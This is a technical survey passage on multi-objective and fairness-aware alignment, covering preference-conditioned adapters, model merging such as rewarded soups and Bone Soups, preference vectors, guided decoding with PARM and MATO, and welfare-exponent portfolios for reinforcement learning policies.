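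HoE beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3, with a hypervolume of 0.784 against 0.763 on the helpfulness and harmlessness task and 0.558 against 0.529 on the mathematics task. Its spans were also wider on both tasks. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE again had a wider accuracy span than LambdaMix (0.77 against 0.48), but the extra range lay at low accuracy, and HoE's hypervolume was lower.

On the rewriting task, LambdaMix with Qwen3.6-27B got identical scores at five of the 11 settings, so a deployer who moved the setting within that range would see no change. This was apparently because the model already kept nearly all the wording and different mixtures chose the same rewrites. Without separate normalisation, all 11 results were distinct, but the privacy reward had three reversals. The test set has only 111 comments, so on Qwen3.5-9B the normalised version's privacy span of 0.072 amounts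 to eight comments, and the prompted model's 0.009 amounts to one.

### Why the mixture and the objective must vary together

Karouzos and Aletras then separated the two jobs that the preference weights do in training. One variant changed the adapter mixture but always weighted the rewards equally. Another changed the importance of the rewards but always answered with an equal mixture. A third kept both at (0.5, 0.5). They tested every variant at the same 11 mixtures, and for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B they found:

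| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward importance together | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward importance only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only one of the two lists gave about as little control as varying neither. The mixing formula probably explains this because, as in CLP, it makes each adapter's gradient proportional to its share of the mixture. If the shares are always equal, both adapters get the same training signal apart from their random starting values, so neither becomes the helpfulness adapter. If the shares vary but the goal stays balanced, the adapters train at different times towards the same goal and end up alike. The first adapter learns something the other doesn't only if its share is high when helpfulness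 has high importance. The pattern held on the other two tasks, where the accuracy span was 0.287 with both lists varying and at most 0.050 with only one varying. Karouzos and Aletras have not yet tested whether the two lists must match exactly, or whether LambdaMix works with more than two rewards.

Spans and reversals describe averages over a test set, and the scores for a single question can follow a different pattern. For example, the LambdaMix version of Qwen3.5-9B refused to answer a question about manipulation techniques in marketing when all the preference weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights it explained false scarcity and included a warning, and with all the weight on helpfulness it explained misleading price comparisons. The helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, as intended. The harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8, so on this question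 equal weights produced the most harmful of the three answers.

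## Merging separately trained models

Conditional Language Policy and LambdaMix average several sets of parameters, but they train those sets together while the preference weights vary. Rewarded soups, an earlier method, trains the models separately, without preference weights, and averages them after training. Nearly all experiments on merging use rewards for qualities of an output, such as completeness or factuality, not for people's welfare.

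### How a rewarded soup works

Rame and colleagues describe three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of one pre-trained model on each reward. With *N* rewards, this produces *N* specialists with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
2. Draw many lists of interpolation coefficients $\lambda_i$, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Average the specialists' parameters according to each list, measure the user's own reward on validation data (examples kept out of training), and keep the list with the highest score.
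3. Answer with the network whose parameters are $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$.

The merged network is the same size as one specialist, so it takes no more compute to run. Changing the trade-off between rewards only requires averaging the specialists' parameters in different proportions. Rame and colleagues compare merging with training a separate model on each weighted sum of the rewards, which takes one training run per weighting instead of one per reward.

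It isn't obvious that averaging should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i) \quad \text{for every reward } k \text{ and every } \lambda.$$

If one specialist earns (10, 2) and another earns (4, 8), the equal average of the two must earn at least (7, 5). The other hypothesis is that merging reaches the whole Pareto front:

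$$\text{for every Pareto-optimal } \theta \text{ there is a } \lambda \text{ with } R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) = R_k(\theta) \text{ for all } k.$$

Pareto optimality is a much stronger requirement than linear mode connectivity. A merged model that earns exactly (7, 5) satisfies linear mode connectivity, but it is not Pareto-optimal if ordinary training on both rewards could reach (9, 7). Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a large model, so Rame and colleagues compare merged models with models trained on mixtures of the rewards.

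Both hypotheses depend on a shared start. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their neurons in different roles, and averaging them then mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning from one pre-trained model keeps the specialists close together, and averaging their parameters is then almost the same as averaging their predictions. Let $f(\theta)$ be a network's prediction and $\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$ the merged parameters. To a first approximation,

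$$f(\theta_1) \approx f(\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\, \nabla f \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_2), \qquad f(\theta_2) \approx f(\theta_\lambda) - (1-\lambda)\, \nabla f \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

If we multiply the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then add them, the correction terms cancel and leave $f(\theta_\lambda)$. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Longer training could therefore increase this error by moving them further apart, but merging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps on two tasks.

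### How merged models compare with trained mixtures

The main language experiments trained LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. Rame and colleagues define hypervolume in an unusual way, as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On Reuters news, the trained mixtures did somewhat better than the soup, scoring 0.340 against 0.367. On Reddit posts, the soup did marginally better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. The soup needed only two training runs.

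One test article reported that vigilante mobs in Malawi were killing people they believed were vampires. The completeness specialist's summary included the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy. The factuality specialist's summary included only the statement that "vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death". When the factuality specialist's coefficient was between 0.2 and 0.4, the merged model's summary included a death toll of nine, which was in neither specialist's summary.

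The results on other tasks varied:

- In image captioning, with two measures of overlap with human captions as rewards, the soup and the trained mixtures had the same hypervolume, 0.140. An equal average of five specialists beat the starting model on every measure except the one on which that model had already been trained.
- In image generation, with two scores for aesthetic quality, the soup beat the trained mixture. Giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 improved even the first specialist's own score.
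- In a simulation of a walking humanoid, one reward counted only speed and the other also penalised forceful movements. A mixture trained halfway between them did slightly better than the soup.

Rame and colleagues found that merging models has the largest advantage over training one model on a mixture of rewards when the rewards are similar. In captioning, for example, training on the METEOR metric worsened the other scores, and the model trained on a mixture beat the merged model when METEOR was one of the two rewards. In image generation, adding a reward inversely correlated with image quality also worsened the results. Rame and colleagues expect less favourable results when rewards are fully opposed. Groups competing over a limited resource may have such rewards, so merging their policies may work less well.

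One of their experiments resembles a choice between groups, although it didn't involve people's welfare. A model had to locate objects in pictures, with separate rewards for accuracy on small, medium and large objects. Training on the small-object reward alone made the model worse at large objects. Equally averaging the three models trained this way, one per reward, only restored the starting model's performance, and training on all three rewards together did about as well.

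### Choosing the interpolation coefficients

A deployer can set each specialist's interpolation coefficient, which is its share of the average, equal to the preference weight, which is how much that specialist's reward counts. This requires no validation data. On the captioning task with two rewards, Rame and colleagues found that this method and choosing the coefficients on separate data were both close to optimal across the whole range of preferences.

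Their proofs show when setting them equal should work. They cover only quadratic rewards, which fall away from a peak in proportion to squared distance. This is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning barely moves the parameters. In the simplest case,

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta_i$ is how sharply reward *i* falls. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives $\sum_i w_i \eta_i (\theta - \theta_i) = 0$, so the best parameters are an average of the specialists with coefficients

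$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_i \eta_i}{\sum_j w_j \eta_j}.$$

The best coefficients therefore equal the preference weights only if all the rewards fall equally sharply. If the second reward falls four times as sharply as the first, the best coefficients for equal preference weights are (0.2, 0.8). The units of the rewards matter for the same reason. Multiplying the second reward by 10 doesn't move its peak, and so doesn't change its specialist, but it makes $\eta_2$ ten times larger. A deployer who sets the coefficients equal to the preference weights gets the same merged model before and after the change, although the second reward now counts for much more in the weighted sum.

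More realistically, each reward can fall at different rates along different parameters. The best policy may then need a separate coefficient for every parameter, whereas a soup uses the same coefficients for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound how much reward the soup loses as a result when there are two rewards. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. With equal preference weights, the best soup scores 0.75. If the two rewards' rates never differ by more than a factor of 2 along any parameter, no policy can beat the soup by more than 0.028. If they can differ by a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.167.

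If merging reaches the whole Pareto front, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, some list of coefficients gives an optimal model. Any policy that dominated the user's best policy would also have a higher weighted sum, so the best policy must be on the front. A user who cares about something the training rewards omit has no such guarantee, because a policy that dominates on those rewards could be worse for that user. The same argument would apply to any welfare function that increases with every training reward, including the power mean with a finite *p*. But Rame and colleagues claim the guarantee only for weighted sums, which they also use in their loss bound and their comparisons with trained mixtures. A deployer who wants to maximise a power mean would have to search for the coefficients after training.

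In practice, merging often helped users outside the guarantee too. When Rame and colleagues evaluated captions with measures that were not weighted sums of the two training rewards, intermediate averages of the two specialist models consistently beat both specialists. The best coefficient depended on which training reward the new measure resembled, so the deployer needs validation data to choose the coefficient for such measures.

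### Bone Soups and Pareto Merging

Even well-chosen coefficients can't help if the best policy does not lie between the specialists. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a "model" that has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging them equally gives (2, 0), but the best point for equal preference weights is (2, −0.6). Xie and colleagues instead average two "backbone" models trained on mixed rewards, one with preference weights of (0.4, 0.6) and the other with (0.6, 0.4). The table shows how much each step contributes.

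| Method | Resulting point | Average of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, coefficients (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Specialists, best coefficients (0.29, 0.71) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Backbones, coefficients (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

Tuning the coefficients closes about 70 per cent of the gap, and the backbones close nearly all of it.

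In the full method, each backbone is trained with a preference weight β on its main reward and the rest divided equally among the others. Short trial runs are used to choose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The merging coefficients are set so that the weighted average of the backbones' preference weights equals the requested preference weights. With two rewards and β = 0.7, a request for (0.6, 0.4) gives coefficients of (0.75, 0.25), since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A request for (1, 0) gives (1.75, −0.75), which places the merged model beyond the first backbone, not between the two.

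On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, replacing rewarded soups with Bone Soups raised hypervolume (higher is better) from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, and from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness against humour. The largest gain was on summaries, from 0.61 to 1.12. On a smaller model that answered questions, the gains were 0.03 to 0.07. Controllability rose from 0.84 to 1.00 on helpfulness against harmlessness, but fell from 0.98 to 0.93 on one of the question-answering trade-offs. Xie and colleagues also pushed each merged model further from its starting point, by an amount tuned on validation data, which may explain some of the improvement. Unlike rewarded soups, Bone Soups trains every backbone on every reward, so adding a reward means training all the backbones again.

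Storage is another problem, because a deployer who wants to change the coefficients later has to keep every specialist. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, store one merged model and a small adjustable part:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \theta_{\text{merged}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k M_k.$$

Each $M_k$ is a low-rank matrix, and the matrices share most of their parameters. The algorithm learns them after merging by drawing random preference weights and optimising smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, the target that Kubo and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. It needs either no data or only unlabelled examples. When it uses unlabelled examples, it trains the merged model to make confident predictions. For two image classifiers, the result has 114.0 million parameters, while a rewarded soup stores 226.7 million.

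Chen and Kwok then merged eight image classifiers. Plain averaging gave a mean accuracy of 65.8 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the separate classifiers. AdaMerging, an existing method that learns its coefficients from unlabelled data, reached 80.1 per cent. Adding Pareto Merging with equal preference weights raised this to 84.9 per cent. Giving half of the preference weight to whichever task was being tested raised it only to 85.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from better merging rather than from following a preference. On a texture-recognition task, the extra weight lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 64.0 per cent. Chen and Kwok left language models to future work.

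### Preference vectors and alignment vectors

Developers can also store what training changed and add it to a model in any amount. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each quality. One learns from human comparisons as usual, and the other learns from the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so it comes to prefer the worse answers. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, and the deployer uses

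$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{help}}\,(\theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}) + a_{\text{harmless}}\,(\theta_{\text{harmless}+} - \theta_{\text{harmless}-}).$$

The scaling coefficients *a* don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both can be 1. A negative value reverses the effect. When Liang and colleagues varied the coefficients from −1 to 1, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly in the intended directions.

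The vectors improve on merging models trained only on good behaviour. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, adding only the changes from the two ordinary models gave scores of 1.27 for harmlessness and 1.45 for helpfulness. Also subtracting the changes from the two opposite models raised these scores to 3.25 and 2.00. The two models in each pair were not mirror images, so the opposite model adds information.

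The comparison with rewarded soups is more mixed:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Preference vectors | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Harmlessness score | 3.25 | 5.57 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 10.1% | 18.9% |
| Training time on eight graphics cards | 4 hours | 31 hours |

A small human evaluation compared Liang and colleagues' preference vectors with three other methods, including rewarded soups. Preference vectors won 77.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness, and rewarded soups won 38.4 per cent. On harmlessness, rewarded soups won 58.6 per cent and preference vectors won 52.2 per cent. Preference vectors' lower refusal rate and shorter training time probably come from the training algorithm rather than the vectors, because Liang and colleagues used DPO while the soups used reinforcement learning. When they built preference vectors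 with reinforcement learning, the model refused 69.8 per cent of harmless questions.

New vectors can be added without retraining the old ones, but the vectors interfere with each other. In a 3-billion-parameter model, adding a vector for emotional support to those for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the honesty score from −1.17 to −1.86, below the base model's −1.58. With an honesty vector added as well, all four scores were above the base model's, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

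Alignment vectors need only one trained model for each scale. In *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prefer expert answers to medical questions over generic ones, and generic answers over refusals to advise. They subtracted the original model's weights from the trained model's to get a vector, then added it back to the original with positive or negative coefficients. They published the method in 2026 as *MEAV*.

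They checked whether the model gave the highest probability to an expert answer, a generic answer or a refusal, all prepared in advance. With a coefficient of 0.5, the expert answer ranked first for 95 per cent of questions. With −1.2, the refusal ranked first for 84 per cent, compared with only 15 per cent when the prompt instead told the model to avoid medical advice. The middle of the scale was less reliable. At −0.7, the setting for generic answers, the generic answer ranked first for only 44 per cent. With a similar vector for safety, positive coefficients made the model steadily safer, but negative ones had inconsistent effects.

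The vectors also affected other subjects, which makes it difficult to control each subject independently. At −1.2, the medical vector made refusals the most likely answer to 77 per cent of financial questions and 74 per cent of legal ones. Shahriar and colleagues searched for coefficients that would produce each of the 27 combinations of three behaviours in three subjects, and succeeded for 22. They counted a behaviour as achieved if it was the most common of the three, which in one reported case meant 36 per cent of questions. Models trained for one combination reached at least 90 per cent in the cases they reported.

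They describe the search as 12 times faster than training for all 27 combinations, since it took about 155 hours instead of 1,944. The 155 hours exclude the three training runs that produced the vectors, which took about 72 hours each. With those included, the total is 371 hours, so the method is about five times faster. A deployer who needs only one combination would do better to train for it directly, in 72 hours.

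### Guiding a frozen model

Merging requires specialists as large as the model that will answer. If that model is too expensive to train, a deployer can leave it frozen and combine its predictions with those of a smaller model. Guided decoding multiplies the probabilities that the two models give each possible next token:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\; \pi_{\text{reward}}(y_t \mid \mathbf{w})^{1/\beta}.$$

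Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen base model, $\pi_{\text{reward}}$ is the smaller model, and β controls how strongly the smaller model affects the output. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the smaller model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "Sorry" has a probability of 0.73 after normalization.

The smaller model, called an autoregressive reward model, is a language model trained on pairs of answers to give the better answer higher probability. Its reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. An earlier system, GenARM, trains one such model for each quality and combines them according to the requested preference weights. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PARM* that all the reward models have to run for every token and that, because each is trained separately,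 their combined effect may not match those weights.

PARM trains a single reward model that takes the preference weights as input. Each layer has its frozen parameters plus

$$s\,\big(B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2\, W_2(\mathbf{w})\, A_2\big),$$

where the first product is the same for every setting and the second changes with the setting. In the experiments, $W_2$ is a 4-by-4 matrix, so the preference weights control just 16 numbers in each adapted set of parameters. As in Conditional Language Policy, each training step draws a new **w**, which here weights the losses for the different qualities.

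Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca-7B. They also measured the mean inner product, which at each setting multiplies each reward by its requested preference weight and adds the results, then averages these sums over all settings.

| Method | What runs for each token | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | one merged model | 69.79 | 1.40 |
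| MOD | two specialists | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | base model and two reward models | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | base model and one reward model | 113.38 | 2.59 |

MOD, a method from 2024, combines the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters. GenARM had the second-highest hypervolume but the lowest inner product, so it produced a good range of outcomes but didn't match them well to the requests. PARM was best on both measures, but it trained for two passes over the data and the other methods for one. The large gap between MOD and rewarded soups may also depend on the set-up. *Bone Soups* compared the two on helpfulness and harmlessness, using specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and reported hypervolumes of 1.08 and 1.06.

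A small reward model can guide a much larger base model without anyone having to train the larger one. With a 7-billion-parameter PARM guiding a 65-billion-parameter model, hypervolume was 121.73, against 114.76 for GenARM, and the mean inner product was 3.46, against 1.81. The reward model has to run alongside the base model for every token, whereas a merged model runs alone. PARM replaces GenARM's three reward models with one, but generation is less than three times faster because the base model still has to run. When a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter base model, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 with GenARM.

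Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's shared part and its preference-dependent part interfere with each other, because both extract features from the same text. UniARM extracts one set of features and uses the preference weights only to rescale and shift them:

$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma_{\mathbf{w}}) \odot h + \eta_{\mathbf{w}}.$$

Here *h* is the list of shared features, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the network computes the lists $\gamma_{\mathbf{w}}$ and $\eta_{\mathbf{w}}$ from the preference weights. In tests that traded off helpfulness against harmlessness, this method raised hypervolume by 18.5 per cent and the mean inner product by 30.2 per cent over PARM, without adding parameters or slowing answers. When the reward model guided a larger base model, the gains were 9.1 and 6.8 per cent.

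In May 2026, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, removed the trained reward model altogether. MATO runs the base model with and without an instruction such as "use concise language". If the instruction makes a token more likely, the token counts as serving that preference. As the answer grows, MATO adds up these scores and shifts weight towards whichever preference the answer has served least:

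$$w_k \ \propto\ w_k^{\text{initial}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat R_k}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the running score for preference *k*. If two preferences start with equal weights and their running scores are 2 and 0, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88 at τ = 1, but only 0.45 and 0.55 at τ = 10. The deployer's preference weights are therefore only a starting point, and τ determines how far the system may depart from them. In tests with four preferences per question on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, another language model scored the worst-served preference at 3.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the best earlier training-free method and 2.96 for putting all the preferences in the prompt.

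## Setting the inequality exponent after training

The models described so far take preference weights or interpolation coefficients, so a deployer cannot directly enter an exponent such as *p* = 0. The deployer can instead look for weights that match the exponent, choose from a stored set of policies, or correct a finished policy as it acts. Alternatively, developers can train a policy that takes a fairness setting as input.

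### Converting an exponent into preference weights

Suppose two groups can get any expected rewards $(u_1, u_2)$ on or below the curve

$$\left(\frac{u_1}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{u_2}{5}\right)^2 = 1.$$

The curve bends outwards, so each pair of preference weights has one best outcome. At that outcome, a tiny move along the curve leaves the weighted sum unchanged, which means that $w_1\,du_1 + w_2\,du_2 = 0$. At the best outcome for a power mean, a tiny move leaves the power mean unchanged instead. The power mean responds to each group's reward at the rate

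$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{N}\, M_p^{\,1-p}\, u_i^{\,p-1}.$$

Everything before $u_i^{\,p-1}$ is the same for all groups. The two conditions therefore agree when each preference weight is proportional to that group's reward raised to the power *p* − 1:

$$w_i = \frac{u_i^{\,p-1}}{\sum_j u_j^{\,p-1}}.$$

On this curve, the best outcome for a weighted sum has $u_1/u_2 = 4w_1/w_2$. Substituting the weights gives $u_1/u_2 = 4^{1/(2-p)}$, which leads to these values:

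| Exponent *p* | Best outcome | Matching preference weight on group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8.94, 2.24) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (7.83, 3.11) | 0.39 |
| 0 | (7.07, 3.54) | 0.33 |
| −1 | (6.22, 3.92) | 0.28 |
| −∞ | (4.47, 4.47) | 0.20 |

In the last row the rewards are equal, so the slope of the curve determines the weights instead of the formula. At (4.47, 4.47), group 1 would gain about 4 for every 1 that group 2 gave up. To prevent that trade, group 2 needs four times group 1's weight, so group 1's weight is 1/5.

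The same relation appears in some training algorithms. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train several cooperating agents and divide each agent's advantage by its expected reward raised to the power α, where α equals 1 − *p*. Agents that already do well therefore have less influence on the next update. The researchers fix α before training, so a deployer can't change it afterwards.

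### Finding the weights by search

The formula for the weights contains the rewards that the deployer is trying to find. An obvious approach is to guess some weights, measure the rewards, compute new weights from them and repeat. With a preference-conditioned policy, each round requires only an evaluation, with no further training.

At *p* = 0 on the curve above, the procedure never converges. With equal weights, the policy produces rewards of (8.94, 2.24). Group 1's reward is four times group 2's, so the formula gives group 1 a quarter of group 2's weight, or 1/5 against 4/5. With those weights the policy produces (4.47, 4.47), and because these rewards are equal, the formula returns to equal weights and the cycle repeats. Group 1's weight therefore alternates between 1/2 and 1/5, while the correct value is 1/3.

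Damping solves this by moving only halfway to the new weights each round. Group 1's weight then goes from 0.5 to 0.35, to 0.3335 and then to 0.3333. The amount of damping needed depends on the exponent. On this curve, each undamped round multiplies the error in the logarithm of $w_1/w_2$ by *p* − 1. The error shrinks when *p* is between 0 and 1, stays the same size at *p* = 0 and grows below that. At *p* = −1 without damping, group 1's weight swings from 0.5 to 0.06 and then to 0.94. Half-steps make the error shrink for exponents above −2, and lower exponents need smaller steps.

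With few groups, it is simpler to test a grid of settings and compute the power mean of the measured rewards at each one. If the deployer tries weights in steps of a tenth, the best weight for *p* = 0 is 0.3. This weight gives rewards of (6.51, 3.80), with a geometric mean of 4.97, compared with a best possible value of 5.

The deployer has to repeat the search when circumstances change, because the matching weights depend on what is achievable. Suppose the most that group 2 can get falls from 5 to 2. The weight on group 1 that matches *p* = 0, the geometric mean, then falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If the deployer keeps the old weight, group 2 gets 0.74 instead of the 1.41 it would get under the geometric mean. An exponent and a set of weights that give the same outcome at the time of the search can therefore give different outcomes later.

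The conversion is also limited in the earlier case of the straight edge between policies A and B, where a range of exponents matched the single weight of 1/3, so no search over weights could distinguish between those exponents. The derivation also assumes that the deployer wants the welfare of expected rewards. A deployer who wants expected welfare instead has to compute the power mean for each run, average the results and compare settings on that average.

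For a merged model such as a rewarded soup, the deployer can skip the preference weights and pick the interpolation coefficients that give the highest power mean on validation data. With three specialists and coefficients in steps of 0.1, there are 66 candidates, and the deployer can reuse the same measurements of each group's average reward for every *p*. At low *p*, the score depends mostly on the group with the lowest measured reward. If that group has few validation examples, the search will tend to pick a model that did well on them by chance, so the deployer needs a second dataset to check the chosen model.

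*Projection Optimization* (2025) offers a more direct method for language models. It combines rewards for several objectives using a weighted power formula with an exponent *p* that the developer chooses. The usual shortcut for combining separately trained policies works only for a linear sum, so the method sets a minimum combined reward and defines a target set of all the lists of rewards that reach it. Once each objective has its own policy, the practical version needs almost no further training. This is the closest that published language-model work comes to choosing the exponent after training, although the developer applies *p* when combining the policies and never gives it to the model. The method also combines objectives, which represent people's welfare only if the developer defines them that way.

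### Keeping a portfolio of policies

Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, without using weights. They guarantee that for every *p* from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen fraction *c* of the best possible welfare.

The curved frontier shows why a few policies can be enough. The policy that gives both groups 4.47 scores 4.47 at every exponent. The best possible score rises from 4.47 at minus infinity to 5.59 at *p* = 1, so this policy always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best score. Adding the policy for *p* = 0 raises that minimum to 94.9 per cent. These percentages measure the welfare score, not what each group gets. At *p* = 1, the equal policy achieves 80 per cent of the best average, but it gives group 1 half as much as the best policy would and group 2 twice as much.

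The algorithm works upwards through the exponents:

1. It starts at $p_0 = -\ln N / \ln(1/c)$, where *N* is the number of stakeholders. At or below this value, no power mean exceeds the minimum by more than a factor of 1/*c*, so the best policy for $p_0$ covers everything down to minus infinity. With 12 stakeholders and *c* = 0.9, $p_0$ is about −23.6.
2. It finds the best policy for the current exponent and adds it to the portfolio.
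3. It searches for a higher exponent up to which that policy is still good enough, repeatedly halving the range it has left to check.
4. It moves to that exponent and repeats the process until it reaches 1.

The third step can cover a whole interval with one comparison because a power mean never falls as *p* rises. Suppose the policy's score at exponent *a* is at least *c* times the best possible score at a higher exponent *b*. At any exponent in between, the policy's score is at least as high as at *a*, and the best possible score is no higher than at *b*. The policy therefore achieves at least *c* times the best possible score at every exponent from *a* to *b*.

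The proof shows that the portfolio contains at most $2 + 2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/c)$ policies, where κ is the largest possible reward in one step divided by the smallest. With κ = 10 and *c* = 0.9, the limit is 45 policies. The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in this limit, and it has only a very weak effect on the number of optimisations (searches for the best policy at one exponent).

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in three settings. In the first, a simulated taxi serves four routes on a six-by-six grid and can carry one passenger at a time. In the second, an agency distributes aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a cluster whose need it doesn't fully meet has a 30 per cent chance of needing more. The third uses data from ARMMAN's telephone programme. The table shows some of the results. The ratio is the portfolio's welfare divided by the best available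 welfare, at the exponent where the ratio is lowest.

| Setting | Policies kept | Ratio | Optimisations | Ratio with random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.890 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.888 |
| Telephone programme | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.941 |
| Telephone programme | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.67 |
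| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.65 |

In the disaster setting, four policies did almost as well as using the best policy for each exponent, but finding them took 43 optimisations. Each optimisation took little compute in these experiments because the algorithm only picked the best from a finite set of existing policies. A developer who wanted the best of all possible policies would need a training run for each optimisation. The ratios also compare policies only within that finite set, so they don't show how much welfare a better policy outside it could have added.

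The taxi portfolio with eight policies reached 0.87, short of the guaranteed 0.9 that Kim and colleagues had asked for. They attribute this to randomness in the learning algorithm, which doesn't always find the best policy. The proof also assumes that every reward is positive, but the taxi earns nothing for moving and loses 10 for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place.

To save computation, developers can use a version of the algorithm that runs a fixed number of optimisations. It solves for a low exponent and for *p* = 1, then repeatedly splits whichever interval looks worst covered. In the disaster setting it reached 0.921 with four optimisations, and a fifth brought no improvement. In the telephone programme it reached 0.982 with five, where the full algorithm needed seven. Developers can also start each optimisation from the policy for a nearby exponent. Kim and colleagues prove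 a limit on how far that starting policy can be from the best, but the limit is loose. With κ = 10, it is useful only if the two exponents differ by less than about 0.04.

A portfolio lets the deployer see the consequences before choosing. For the telephone programme, Kim and colleagues show three policies side by side, with bars showing each one's total reward in every age and education bracket. A health worker can compare those bars without knowing what an exponent is. However, the bars may hide a judgement about how much each person counts. In the disaster setting, the power mean treats clusters alike, although the smallest has 36 people and the largest has 2,782. A person in the smallest cluster therefore counts about 77 times as much as a person in the largest, and changing *p* does not correct this.

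### Reweighting a frozen policy's actions

A developer may have only one policy, trained to maximise the total reward, and no budget for another. The method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, leaves such a policy frozen and adjusts the probabilities of its actions while it runs. It uses the generalised Gini welfare function instead of the power mean:

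$$\phi(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_N > 0.$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the smallest reward, $u_{(2)}$ the next smallest, and so on. Each weight applies to a rank, so the worst-off group gets the largest weight, whichever group it is.

Because of this, the best action can depend on the rewards each group has already received. Suppose the policy has one step left and can give 1 to either group, and the Gini weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the groups have received (10, 2) so far, helping group 2 gives a final welfare of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75, while helping group 1 gives 4.25. If they have received (2, 10), helping group 1 is better, even though the policy faces the same situation. The same is true of the power mean for any *p* below 1, so a system that optimises it over whole runs also has to keep track of past rewards.

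The method therefore adds a second network, QFair, which receives the situation *s* and the list *R* of rewards collected so far. It learns to predict how much each action will add to final welfare. Its reward at each step is the increase in welfare, φ(*R* + *r*) − φ(*R*), and over a run these increases add up to the final welfare minus the starting value. Developers train QFair on recorded runs of the frozen policy, with some random actions mixed in. At run time the adjusted policy is

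$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \ \propto\ \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(k\,\bar Q(s, R, a)\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is QFair's prediction, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the available actions, and *k* is the strength of the adjustment. If the frozen policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and QFair prefers the second, the probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.40 at *k* = 0.5, and 0.35 and 0.65 at *k* = 1.

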